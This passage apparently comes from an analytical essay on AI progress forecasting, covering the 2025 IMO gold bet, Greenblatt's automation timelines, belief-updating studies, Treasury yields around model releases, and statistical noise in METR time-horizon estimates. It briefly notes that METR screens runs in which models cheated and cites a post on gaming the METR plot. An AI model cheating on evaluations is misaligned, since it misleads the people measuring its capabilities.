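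### July 2025

On July 19, 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems from that year's Olympiad and scored 35 points out of 42, the threshold for gold. The model had the same two sessions of four and a half hours as the students, used no tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced an officially graded gold, with the same score on the same five problems (Willison 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). A year earlier, DeepMind's specialized systems had solved four problems, enough for a silver medal. Willison recounts that people first had to translate those problems into formal language, and that some solutions took up to three days.

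Christiano confirmed that the bet had gone Yudkowsky's way. The hardest problem, a piece of combinatorics, beat both companies' models.

Yudkowsky's 16% and Christiano's 8% give a likelihood ratio of 2 in Yudkowsky's favor. Someone who had trusted the two men equally should now be 67% confident that Yudkowsky's forecast came from the better view of AI mathematics. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 to 0.84 in Christiano's favor, and that person's confidence in Christiano's view would have risen only to 52%. The calculation is simple because both numbers were public, but the result is sensitive to them. If Christiano had kept his original 4%, the ratio would have been 4 and the confidence in Yudkowsky's view 80%.

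That halving of the evidence came from looking at old exam papers, not from any news about AI. In a note on Manifold's prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he had overestimated the difficulty of tasks in a field he knew well. He also thought Yudkowsky had picked the one of Christiano's forecasts that looked most wrong. But he didn't think this explained the whole miss, since progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected even before the 2025 contest.

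By then forecasters had already absorbed a lot of it. The median forecast for an Olympiad gold was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later and 2026 by July 2024, according to figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). The ratio of 2 therefore reflects more than three years of news about AI mathematics, and someone who had followed that news had less to learn from the medals.

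The medals also depended on an unusual set of problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings from the US team's coach, who rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the sixth 50. Google had already announced in May that a model had solved a problem rated 30 from a similar contest. Solving five problems with one attempt at each proof showed that the new models were reliable. Failing on the sixth ruled out only extremely rapid progress. With one more hard problem and one fewer easy one, the same models might well have missed gold, and Yudkowsky would then have lost the bet.

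Mowshowitz thought the method mattered more than the medal, because OpenAI had used a general-purpose model with little Olympiad-specific training. That seems right. But the bet didn't include a probability for how an AI would win gold, so anyone who counts the method as extra evidence has to guess the likelihood ratio after the fact, as with AlphaGo Zero.

### From a medal to takeoff speed

Raising the probability of hard takeoff from 30% to 50% requires a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, which is more than the bet's own ratio of 2. So Christiano must have thought gold would be direct evidence about takeoff, apart from any credibility it gave Yudkowsky as a forecaster. He reasoned that gold would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limit takeoff more than the slow, smooth scaling of machine learning does.

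The same post gives good reasons to expect a smaller update. Theorem proving had hardly any trend to extrapolate. Few people had invested in it, so a sudden advance wouldn't contradict Christiano's belief that progress is smooth in crowded fields. It also had little economic importance, and he thought he and Yudkowsky favored similar methods for it. When a commenter objected that doubling Yudkowsky's weight was far too much, Christiano largely agreed and moved the suggestion to a footnote.

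The weak link from the worked calculation can represent all this. Suppose Yudkowsky's view of AI mathematics has probability 0.6 if takeoff will be abrupt and 0.4 if it will be gradual. A likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of his view of the mathematics then becomes a ratio of about 1.14 in favor of abrupt takeoff, and Christiano's 30% probability of abrupt takeoff should rise to 33%. Even if the two questions were perfectly linked, it would rise only to 46%.

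The way AI reached gold is another reason to stay near the low end. DeepMind's score rose from 28 points to 35 in a year. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's effort, described a series of mathematics tests whose problems take top humans about 0.1, 1, 10 and, at the Olympiad, 100 minutes each. That looks like steady progress that reached gold earlier than Christiano expected, which is a reason to shorten timelines but much weaker evidence that progress will suddenly jump.

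More bets like this one would help, but it would take many of them. If Yudkowsky's 16% was the right probability for such events, each independent bet would yield an average of only about 0.05 bits of evidence in his favor, because the event usually wouldn't happen, which would slightly favor Christiano. Going from even odds to 95% takes about 4.2 bits, or some 85 bets. If Yudkowsky said 75% and Christiano 25%, five or six bets would be enough, but Yudkowsky thought it would be very hard to find even one such bet that would resolve within five years.

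## GPT-5, August 2025: a release below expectations and above the trend

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, less than three weeks after announcing its Olympiad result. METR measured its time horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour and 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, the previous record holder, and 1 hour and 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April. METR has since changed its tasks and its statistical model, so later figures for the same models differ somewhat. GPT-5 was the best model METR had tested, yet many people who follow these numbers read the result as a slowdown. Greenblatt lowered his forecast that month, and by April 2026 he had raised it to slightly above where it started. He published his numbers and reasons each time, so we can ask how much of these changes was a response to one release, and whether he changed his mind too much.

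### A slowdown or an acceleration

In a forum post, *tdko's shortform*, tdko compared GPT-5 with a curve from AI 2027 on which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. On that curve, AI would complete four-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of 2025. GPT-5's horizon at 80% success was 25 minutes, which tdko called strong evidence against the curve. AI 2027 had also predicted a score of 85% on a coding benchmark by the end of August, but the best score was about 75%. A member of the AI 2027 team agreed that progress seemed slower than in the scenario, but said the curve was a simplified version of the group's model and GPT-5 didn't strongly contradict the original model.

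METR saw no slowdown. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) noted that AI might recently have been improving even faster than the long-term trend.

Both readings fit the data. GPT-5's time horizon was 0.57 doublings longer than that of o3, released 113 days earlier. The long-run rate of one doubling every 210 days would produce 0.54 doublings in that time, and the 2025 rate of one every 135 days would produce 0.84. The gain was therefore ordinary by historical standards, but because o3 was already well above the old trend line, GPT-5 was above it too.

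The step by itself provided almost no evidence about the trend. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5's time horizon ran from about 1 hour to 4.5 hours. With errors of that size in both measurements, the formula from the worked calculation gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.07 in favor of the slower rate.

### How a forecast can fall when progress speeds up

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029, and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. In August he lowered these to about 15% and 45% in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

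He did this while accepting that progress had sped up. He estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. But he had thought 2025 might bring a much larger speedup. Companies were still spending little on reinforcement learning compared with what they could afford, and he found it plausible that a rapid increase in that spending would produce horizons of around 8 hours by August. That would have been nearly two doublings beyond GPT-5 and well outside METR's error bars.

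Suppose, using invented numbers, that in January Greenblatt gave a 20% chance to a leap of that kind. He would put automation by 2029 at 65% if the leap happened and 15% if it didn't, so his forecast would be 0.2 × 65% + 0.8 × 15% = 25%. If no leap has come by August, his forecast should fall to 15%, even if progress was somewhat faster than in any previous year. Evidence should move a forecast according to what the forecaster expected, not the old trend, so a forecaster who gave substantial weight to a leap may have to lower his forecast after an above-average year.

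The same evidence also counted against a plateau. Greenblatt took the year's progress as a reason to expect fairly fast improvement for longer, and he thought there was a reasonable case for raising his 2033 forecast as a result. He decided that the lack of a leap outweighed this, but he lowered the forecast by only five points. In effect, he became more confident in steady progress, which makes both very early and very late dates less likely.

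His 15% also depended on a chain of further steps. He gave about a 25% chance that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% success by the start of 2028, which would require the horizon to double every 96 days rather than the 170 he expected. Automating research engineering would then probably take well over a year, and fully automating AI research might take another 3 to 18 months.

### One release or a whole year

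A reader of the Redwood Research post asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into a single model. The reader suggested that OpenAI might have wanted the smallest model that could match its competitors, a cheap model that would put pressure on Anthropic's prices, or a model that wouldn't alarm the public. If so, GPT-5 was weak evidence of what OpenAI could build. A commenter in tdko's thread gave some support for this, guessing from the price and speed that GPT-5 was no bigger than GPT-4.1, which came out that spring. Greenblatt also doubted that GPT-5 used a substantially better pretrained model, but he took that as a sign that OpenAI expected weak returns from making one.

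He replied that most of the update had not come from GPT-5, and that the release had only prompted him to write up what he had learned over the year. He conceded that a different title might have been more accurate.

The record mostly supports him. Before the launch, Greenblatt had predicted a horizon of about 2 hours and 45 minutes for GPT-5, so METR's measurement of 2 hours and 17 minutes can't have surprised him much. (Excluding some spurious failures would have raised it to 2 hours and 41 minutes.) He already considered Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 somewhat disappointing for anyone who expected a leap, and he worried that he hadn't adjusted his timelines enough. GPT-5 mattered because it was the last good chance for a leap that summer. He had thought a horizon above 6 hours was unlikely but possible, and that result would have moved him toward shorter timelines.

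People who saw GPT-5 as a modest release drew different conclusions from it. A commenter on *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5* wrote that it had "lengthened many people's timelines" but had shortened the commenter's own, because a race without a runaway leader would attract more money and more competitors. This view is coherent, but it's hard to name a result for GPT-5 that wouldn't have supported it, since a much stronger model would presumably have attracted investors as well.

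### April 2026

The lower forecast looked reasonable for a few months. In November 2025, METR estimated the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's next major coding model, at 2 hours and 42 minutes and described it as on trend. But by the following spring, Greenblatt had raised his estimate of the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 from 15% to just under 30%, as he reported in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026).

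(Part of the rise came from a change of definition. The 30% is for a point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than go back to AI from 2020. For full automation, where losing the humans would slow research by only about 5%, Greenblatt gave roughly 26%. That is closer to what he had forecast in August.)

A single strong release played a small part in this. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were both well above his expectations, but he gave this little weight because some models are bound to be larger jumps than others. Their successors then exceeded his expectations again.

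Greenblatt gave more weight to what he had seen AI do on very large software projects. Claude had written a C compiler almost entirely by itself. In his own experiments, AI agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work on each of two big projects. On tasks like these, an AI can write its own tests, run them easily, and keep fixing whatever fails, so an occasional bad decision does little harm. Greenblatt had expected time horizons on such tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but now thought they were about 20 times as long. He also expected companies to train much larger models in 2026, and thought better software for organizing the agents' work would improve results further.

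But when Greenblatt gave the agents a hard AI research problem, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They didn't get further mostly because they were bad at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue. He thought this kind of judgment was improving substantially more slowly than general skill at carrying out long tasks.

All of these revisions, in August and in April, concerned timelines rather than takeoff speed, including the "almost 2x higher probability". The April post also estimates takeoff speed, with a median of about 1.75 years from the point at which AI researchers are worth more than human ones to AI that beats top experts at essentially all remote work, but Greenblatt didn't present this as a revision of an earlier figure. He thinks early arrival and fast takeoff tend to go together, so moving probability toward 2028 should slightly raise the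 chance of a fast takeoff. His expectation that progress in 2026 would be faster than in 2025 is about the pace before AI researchers are worth more than human ones.

### Testing whether beliefs move too much

A forecast that goes from 25% to 15% and then to 30% looks unstable, and Greenblatt warned that his guesses might change on further reflection. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) provides a way to check such a sequence without knowing what the right forecasts were. It starts from the idea that someone who keeps changing their mind for good reasons should, on average, become more certain.

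They measure uncertainty about a yes-or-no question as $\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the probability of yes. It is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in belief. For one revision, from $\pi_t$ to $\pi_{t+1}$, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty simplifies to

$$(2\pi_t - 1)(\pi_t - \pi_{t+1})$$

Conservation of expected evidence means that a rational forecaster's next belief equals the current one on average, so this expression averages zero. Over many revisions, movement should therefore equal the fall in uncertainty.

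Someone about to see two tosses of a fair coin starts with a 25% belief that both will be heads. If the tosses come up heads then tails, the belief goes from 25% to 50% to 0%, a movement of 0.3125. If the first toss is tails, the belief drops to zero immediately, a movement of 0.0625. Each of these movements occurs in two of the four equally likely outcomes, so the average is 0.1875, which equals the uncertainty at the start.

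For Greenblatt's 25%, 15% and 30%, the movement is 0.01 + 0.0225 = 0.0325. His uncertainty rose by 0.0225, from 0.1875 to 0.21. On average, uncertainty should fall by as much as beliefs move, so the excess movement is 0.0325 + 0.0225 = 0.055. If the last number is the more comparable 26%, the excess is about half as large, 0.027.

This isn't evidence that he was irrational, because the equality holds on average over everything that might have happened, and any single path can miss it. Below 50%, every upward revision adds to excess movement and every downward revision reduces it. In August 2025 Greenblatt would have passed the test easily, since his uncertainty had fallen by 0.06 with a movement of only 0.01. He failed it in April because the news was good for AI progress. If automation hasn't arrived by 2029 and his forecast drops from 30% to zero in one step, the total movement will be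 0.1225, less than the 0.1875 he should have expected at the beginning.

A single path can fail the test only if it moves a lot. Because movement can't be negative, a rational forecaster who starts at 25% has at most a 5% chance of ever accumulating a movement of 3.75, which is 20 times the starting uncertainty. At 15 points per revision, that would take more than 160 revisions. Augenblick and Rabin derive tighter limits, but three forecasts couldn't come near those either. When pooling many people's forecasts, they recommend a total movement of at least 3, which would take about 90 histories like Greenblatt's.

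They did have that much data on geopolitical questions. Between 2011 and 2014, more than three thousand forecasters gave and updated probabilities for nearly 300 events, and on average their beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Forecasters whose beliefs moved a lot on one question tended to move a lot on others. So it would be reasonable to suspect that AI forecasters change their minds too much, but one person's three numbers aren't enough to establish it.

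### Weak evidence and strong evidence

In an experiment, unlike in the movement test, the experimenter knows how strong the evidence is. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, told 500 online participants that a computer had picked one of two decks of cards, green or purple, with equal probability. The decks had different proportions of diamonds and spades, which the participants could see. They then saw one card and said how likely each deck was, with a chance of a bonus for accuracy.

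Suppose the green deck is 55% diamonds and the purple deck 45%. If a diamond is drawn, the probability that it came from the green deck should be 55%. The experiment used 16 strengths of evidence. The weakest cards should move a belief from 50% to about 50.5%, and the strongest should move it to about 95%. Participants overreacted when the right answer was below 60% and underreacted when it was above about 67%. The switch from overreaction to underreaction came at 64%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Participants treated the weakest cards as about twice as informative as they were.

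Earlier experiments had mostly found underreaction, but they had rarely used weak evidence. A release is usually weak evidence about takeoff speed. The surprising release in the worked calculation had a likelihood ratio for takeoff of 1.08, which should move a 30% belief to 31.6%. Augenblick and colleagues fitted a curve to their participants' errors, and it predicts a move to 32.6% instead. That shift is more than half again as large as it should be, but the difference is only one percentage point. The bias they measured is too small to explain a jump from 30% to 50% in the week after a launch.

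Small overreactions could still add up. If a forecaster read all six surprising releases this way and treated each as independent, their belief would reach about 47% instead of the correct 37%. Whether people accumulate errors like this is less clear. Participants who saw three cards at once gave too little weight to the number of cards, which works in the opposite direction. But that result may not apply to models, which come out months apart and are discussed separately.

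Both of Greenblatt's revisions, from 25% to 15% and then to the comparable 26%, correspond to likelihood ratios of about 2. The participants made no large error in either direction when the evidence was about that strong. This is mildly reassuring, but nobody can compute the strength of a year's AI news as they can the strength of evidence from a deck of cards.

Augenblick and colleagues found a similar pattern where people had real money at stake. They applied the movement test to more than 20,000 sporting events on a betting exchange and about 4 million daily prices of S&P 500 options. Prices moved too much long before the outcome, when a day's news usually means little, and not enough near the end. Takeoff forecasts are years from being resolved, so if the pattern carries over, forecasters should be most prone to overreaction now. The experiment gives another reason to suspect this, because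 participants who could buy cards bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones. People might similarly follow every benchmark score and neglect the rarer studies from inside AI companies.

### What bond investors did

Bond investors may also have reacted to AI releases, although the bond market has no obvious connection with benchmarks. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, updated July 2026) examined US government bond yields around 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, including GPT-5's. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks.

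To test whether chance could explain these changes, the paper repeats the calculation thousands of times with random dates from the same years. With a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, and after a correction for testing many kinds of bonds, changes as large as the real ones would occur about 4% of the time. With 30 days on each side, the figure is 13%, so the result is suggestive but depends on the window.

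They also used Metaculus to separate encouraging releases from disappointing ones. The median forecast for general AI moved earlier around 17 of the dates and later around the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17, where the evidence was stronger. Even with the longer window, chance would produce such a result only about 4% of the time. Yields didn't rise around the disappointing releases.

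The fall in yields is puzzling. If investors expected AI to make them much richer, or to kill them, they would have less reason to save, and yields should rise. In a simple model, the fall implies that each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or about 1.5 points over 30 years, which Andrews and Farboodi consider surprisingly large. They discuss other explanations, for example that AI might enrich people who save most of what they gain, which would push yields down. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that good news about AI makes government debt safer by improving the government's finances, though Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against a US default. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren found that yields fell around releases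 of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download, so the overall effect of AI news may be smaller than the results for closed models suggest.

The study is decent evidence that investors take powerful AI seriously and that releases, or the news around them, affect what they do. It can't show whether they reacted by the right amount, since nobody knows how far yields should have moved. It also can't isolate the effect of GPT-5, because Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1 two days earlier. Sixteen of the study's 30 dates fall in 2025, so the windows overlap heavily.

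Andrews and Farboodi also checked a different Metaculus question, on whether human-level AI would exist by 2040, and found that the probability rose by half a percentage point on average even around the 13 "disappointing" releases. This resembles Greenblatt's August revision. A release can push back the expected date of one milestone and still raise the probability of another.

Both of those questions are about timelines. Metaculus also has a question that is much closer to takeoff speed, about the time between an early form of general AI and superintelligence. That question had 344 participants by June 2026, compared with over 1,900 for the one Andrews and Farboodi used to sort the releases.

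## Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6: how noisy the measurement is

METR's interval for GPT-5, from about 1 hour to 4.5 hours, was too wide to infer much about the trend from that one release. The intervals for Anthropic's next big jumps were wider still. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

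The point estimates imply that the horizon grew 2.5-fold in 2.5 months, a doubling every 1.9 months. Cotra withdrew a seven-week-old forecast soon afterward. But the two models' uncertainty intervals overlap from 5.3 hours to more than 20 hours, so the published figures don't rule out that the models were equally good at METR's tasks. How a forecaster should interpret the jump depends on where the errors come from.

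### From task results to hours

METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt each task as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs 2 hours and another needs 8, the geometric mean is 4 hours, while the ordinary average is 5. According to Drew Nguyen and Fithian, about four people typically attempted each task, but for 29% of the tasks METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.

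The AI model then attempts every task, usually six to eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR assumes that the chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer, along a logistic (S-shaped) curve. For a task that takes a person time $t$, the chance is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)\right)}$$

When $t$ equals $h$, the chance of success is 50%, so $h$ is the time horizon. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon at 80% success is $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

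METR chooses the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the model's actual results most probable. If $S_i$ is the share of attempts that succeeded on task $i$, and $w_i$ is the task's weight, this means maximizing

$$\sum_i w_i \left[\, S_i \ln p(t_i) + (1 - S_i) \ln\left(1 - p(t_i)\right) \right]$$

METR weights the tasks because many of them are similar. The suite had about 230 tasks in about 80 families of 1 to 20 tasks each, and a model that can do one task in a family can often do the others. METR therefore divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. Each task in a family of 16 gets a quarter of the weight of a task that is alone in its family, so the whole family counts as four tasks.

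The intervals come from a hierarchical bootstrap, which estimates how much the result could vary with a different sample of tasks. METR draws task families at random from its set of 80, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each chosen family, and attempts within each task, in the same way. It refits the curve to the resampled data and records the horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the interval.

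### Why the intervals are so wide

METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply a horizon at 80% success of only about 1 hour 10 minutes, and therefore a shallow curve with a slope of about 0.6. The curve predicts success on 60% of 6-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks, so an error of ten percentage points in the success rate on long tasks can halve or double the horizon.

Errors of that size are hard to avoid. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) counts 19 tasks in the suite that should take a person more than 8 hours. If a model's true success rate on such tasks is 50%, its measured rate on a random 19 of them will typically be off by about 11 percentage points. The actual fit also uses shorter tasks, but METR's interval for Opus 4.6 implies a similarly large error, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings.

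The top end of 66 hours also reflects how little evidence there was of the model's limits. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those 19 tasks at least some of the time, and the suite contained nothing longer than 30 hours. Some of the bootstrap's artificial data sets happen to omit most of the tasks that the model failed, and the fitted horizon then rises sharply. According to Understanding AI, David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

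Running the same tasks more often would hardly reduce the noise. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted a task repeatedly, it either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of cases. If the attempts were independent, with the success rates that the logistic curve predicts, the figure would be about 60%. An eighth attempt therefore adds little information to the first. For this reason, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), which reanalyzed 24,008 runs on METR's 228 tasks, computed its intervals by resampling whole task families instead of individual runs.

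A shortage of long tasks also makes it easier to raise a model's measured time horizon without making the model much more capable in general. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, many of them cybersecurity and machine learning exercises. One or two more successes there would raise the horizon significantly. Companies train heavily on these kinds of work for their own reasons, though the post doesn't claim that they are aiming at METR's chart.

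### Errors that the interval leaves out

The bootstrap accounts only for uncertainty from which tasks METR happened to have. Alexander Barry of METR examined other sources in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026). Barry still considers task selection the most important source of uncertainty, but several others could change the estimate for Opus 4.6 by about a third.

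| Source of error | Effect on the horizon of Opus 4.6 | Effect on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Few long tasks | 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours | Often a factor of 2 either way |
| Leaving out public tasks | 40% lower | Usually within 5–10% |
| Choice of curve | Up to 35% lower | Generally smaller |
| Noise in human times | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0 to 60% | Little effect before Opus 4.5 |
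| Regularization mistake (since corrected) | Up to 20% lower | Smaller for early models |

Removing the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite, lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference comes from the five tasks in METR's suite that belong to RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning problems. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the success rate rose from 0% to 100% on one of these tasks and from 50% or less to at least 86% on three others. Barry thinks the scores are probably legitimate, because Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, simple checks found no sign of memorization, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimization problems in general. If so, there is no error to correct, but a 40% change from so few tasks shows how fragile the estimate is.

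Because of the curve used to fit the data, a model's estimated horizon can fall when its performance improves. Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is strictly better than it really did, and its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve gives a strong model a near-certain chance of success at very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve shallower. A shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, and with no tasks beyond 30 hours, there is little data to constrain it there. Removing the failures makes the curve steeper, which lowers the 50% horizon and nearly doubles the 80% horizon.

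Using a single slope for all models avoids part of this problem. It also predicted held-out results better than the alternatives Barry tried. With that method, METR's figures imply a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6. Nguyen and Fithian's more flexible curves did better still, but mostly for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, their curves nearly coincide with the simpler ones.

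The human task times are also noisy. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. With this much noise, the tasks that look longest are disproportionately ones whose length METR has overestimated, so a model that solves them gets too much credit. Barry tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the data, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. Barry says this extrapolation is risky, and the results varied widely.

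METR had applied regularization, a statistical technique that penalizes extreme parameter values, to the slope without good reason. This made every curve too shallow and inflated the horizons of the strongest models. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours. Correcting this one mistake in March, less than two weeks later, lowered the estimate to 12 hours.

Most of these changes lower the estimate. With the noise correction and only the private tasks, four different curves all give Opus 4.6 a horizon between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes, at the very bottom of the official interval. But some reasonable changes raise it. If a person works on a task for six hours and gives up, the task probably takes longer than the successful times suggest, and ErnestScribbler found that counting failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. It would therefore be a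 mistake to conclude from the downward corrections alone that the true figure is 5 hours. Thomas Kwa of METR admitted to having no idea whether the true horizon of the earlier model, Opus 4.5, was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

### Ordinary benchmarks

Most of the scores in a launch announcement are simpler than this. They give the percentage of $n$ questions that a model answered correctly. If the questions are a random sample of all those one might have asked, a score of $p$ has a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of

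$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 70% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 9 points either way. With 500 questions, it still extends 4 points either way. Many of the gains companies advertise are smaller than that.

Running the test several times and averaging the scores reduces only part of the error. Suppose a model always gets 60 of 100 questions right, always gets 20 wrong, and gets the other 20 right half the time. One run has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. Averaging eight runs lowers it to 4.1, but no number of runs can bring it below 4.0, because the remaining error comes from which questions are on the test.

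Comparisons between two models can be much more precise, because both answer the same questions. Suppose one model scores 70% and another 74% on the same 500 questions. If the errors were independent, the 4-point difference would have a standard error of 2.8 points and could easily be chance. But suppose the models disagree on only 60 questions, and the better one gets 40 of them right and the other gets 20. The questions they agree on can't affect the difference, and the standard error falls to 1.5 points, which makes the 4-point gap fairly strong evidence of a real difference.

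Adding questions to a benchmark doesn't shrink other differences between scores. A model's score also depends on the wording of the prompt, the tools it can use, how long it may work, and the scaffold, which is the software that passes its actions to the computer. METR chooses a scaffold for each new model by testing on a small separate set of tasks, and adjusts the scaffold to fix spurious failures. METR also checks for runs in which the model cheated, and several people review the suspicious ones. When two companies each report a score from their own setup, part of the gap between their scores may come from differences in setup.

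### The likelihood ratio for the jump

METR switched to a larger task suite between publishing the two horizons, so they are not quite on the same scale. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 older models on the new suite, most results stayed within the old intervals. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's later figure for Opus 4.5 as about 4.9 hours, so the switch hardly affects the comparison.

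Going from 4 hours 49 minutes to 12 hours is a gain of 1.3 doublings. In 2.5 months, a doubling time of 7 months predicts 0.36 doublings and a doubling time of 3.5 months predicts 0.71, so the result is 0.78 above the midpoint. The published intervals imply standard deviations of 0.89 doublings for Opus 4.5 and 0.93 for Opus 4.6. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the gain is $\sqrt{0.89^2 + 0.93^2}$, or about 1.29. The formula from the worked calculation then gives

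$$R = \exp\left(\frac{0.36 \times 0.78}{1.29^2}\right) \approx 1.2$$

A forecaster who began at 46% on the faster trend should move to 50%. With the 0.6 / 0.4 link between trend and takeoff, a 30% belief in fast takeoff should rise to 30.7%. (The intervals stretch further upward than downward, but using only the halves that matter for this comparison leaves the ratio at about 1.2.)

Treating the two errors as independent makes the measurement look noisier than it is, because Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 attempted mostly the same tasks. If the 10-hour tasks in the suite are easier than typical 10-hour tasks, both measured horizons are too long, but the gain between them is still roughly right. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors, the likelihood ratio rises to 1.4, and with a correlation of 0.8 it rises to 2.3. We can't tell from METR's published intervals which correlation is closer,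 because METR runs the bootstrap separately for each model. A better method would draw one resampled set of tasks, estimate both models' horizons from it, record the difference, and repeat. Kwa expects errors in comparisons to be only "a bit smaller", which suggests a moderate correlation.

Some errors, however, fall mainly on one model. Leaving out the public tasks lowers the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40% but barely changes the estimates for most other models. If Opus 4.5 stays at 4.9 hours, the gain shrinks to 0.55 doublings. That is almost exactly halfway between the two predictions, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the gain doesn't favor either trend. Including the public tasks and leaving them out are both defensible. The choice of curve and the noise in human times also tend to have the most effect on the model nearest the upper limit of the task suite, so they can exaggerate each new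 record.

Even perfect measurement wouldn't make this release decisive. The worked calculation also included an error of about 0.7 doublings for everything else that can put a release above or below its trend, such as launch timing. With that error alone, the ratio would be 1.7. Adding it to the independent measurement errors lowers the ratio from 1.2 to slightly more than 1.1.

The same errors matter far less over longer periods. GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes. Reaching Opus 4.6's estimated 12 hours took 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.6 months. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was only 6 hours, the doubling time becomes 5.4 months. In the comparison with Opus 4.5, the same halving changes the doubling time from 1.9 months to about 8. This is the main reason ErnestScribbler could find that doubling times were robust but individual horizons were not. Including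 the uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals for individual models by 14%.

### Cotra's forecast

On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted the longest time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. She started from Opus 4.5's time horizon of about five hours and applied a trend of slightly less than two doublings a year, which gave somewhat under 20 hours. She then added a little in case progress had sped up.

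On March 5 she wrote that this already looked much too conservative. She no longer found it very plausible that, after another ten months of progress at the recent pace, AI would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks. Her new guess was more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

The measured horizon alone couldn't justify such a large revision. If the horizon had grown steadily from Opus 4.5's level to 24 hours in December, the best model would have been at about 6.6 hours in early February. The estimate of 12 hours was 0.9 doublings higher, which is within one standard deviation of the measurement. Ten more months of growth from 12 hours would lead to about 32 hours with a 7-month doubling time and 87 hours with a 3.5-month one. The same growth from the private-task figure of 7 hours 11 minutes would lead to about 19 and 52 hours. Only the 87-hour figure is close to 100 hours.

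Cotra knew how noisy the estimate was and said she didn't take it literally. She gave more weight to what the model had done, including the 14 long tasks it had solved at least once, and to AI agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. These are good reasons to expect more than 24 hours. But if her January forecast followed something like a bell curve in doublings, it implied only about a 1% chance of 100 hours or more. A well-calibrated forecaster should go from 1% to above 50% in seven weeks at most one time in fifty. It seems more likely that her January range was too narrow than that February's evidence was strong enough to justify that change.

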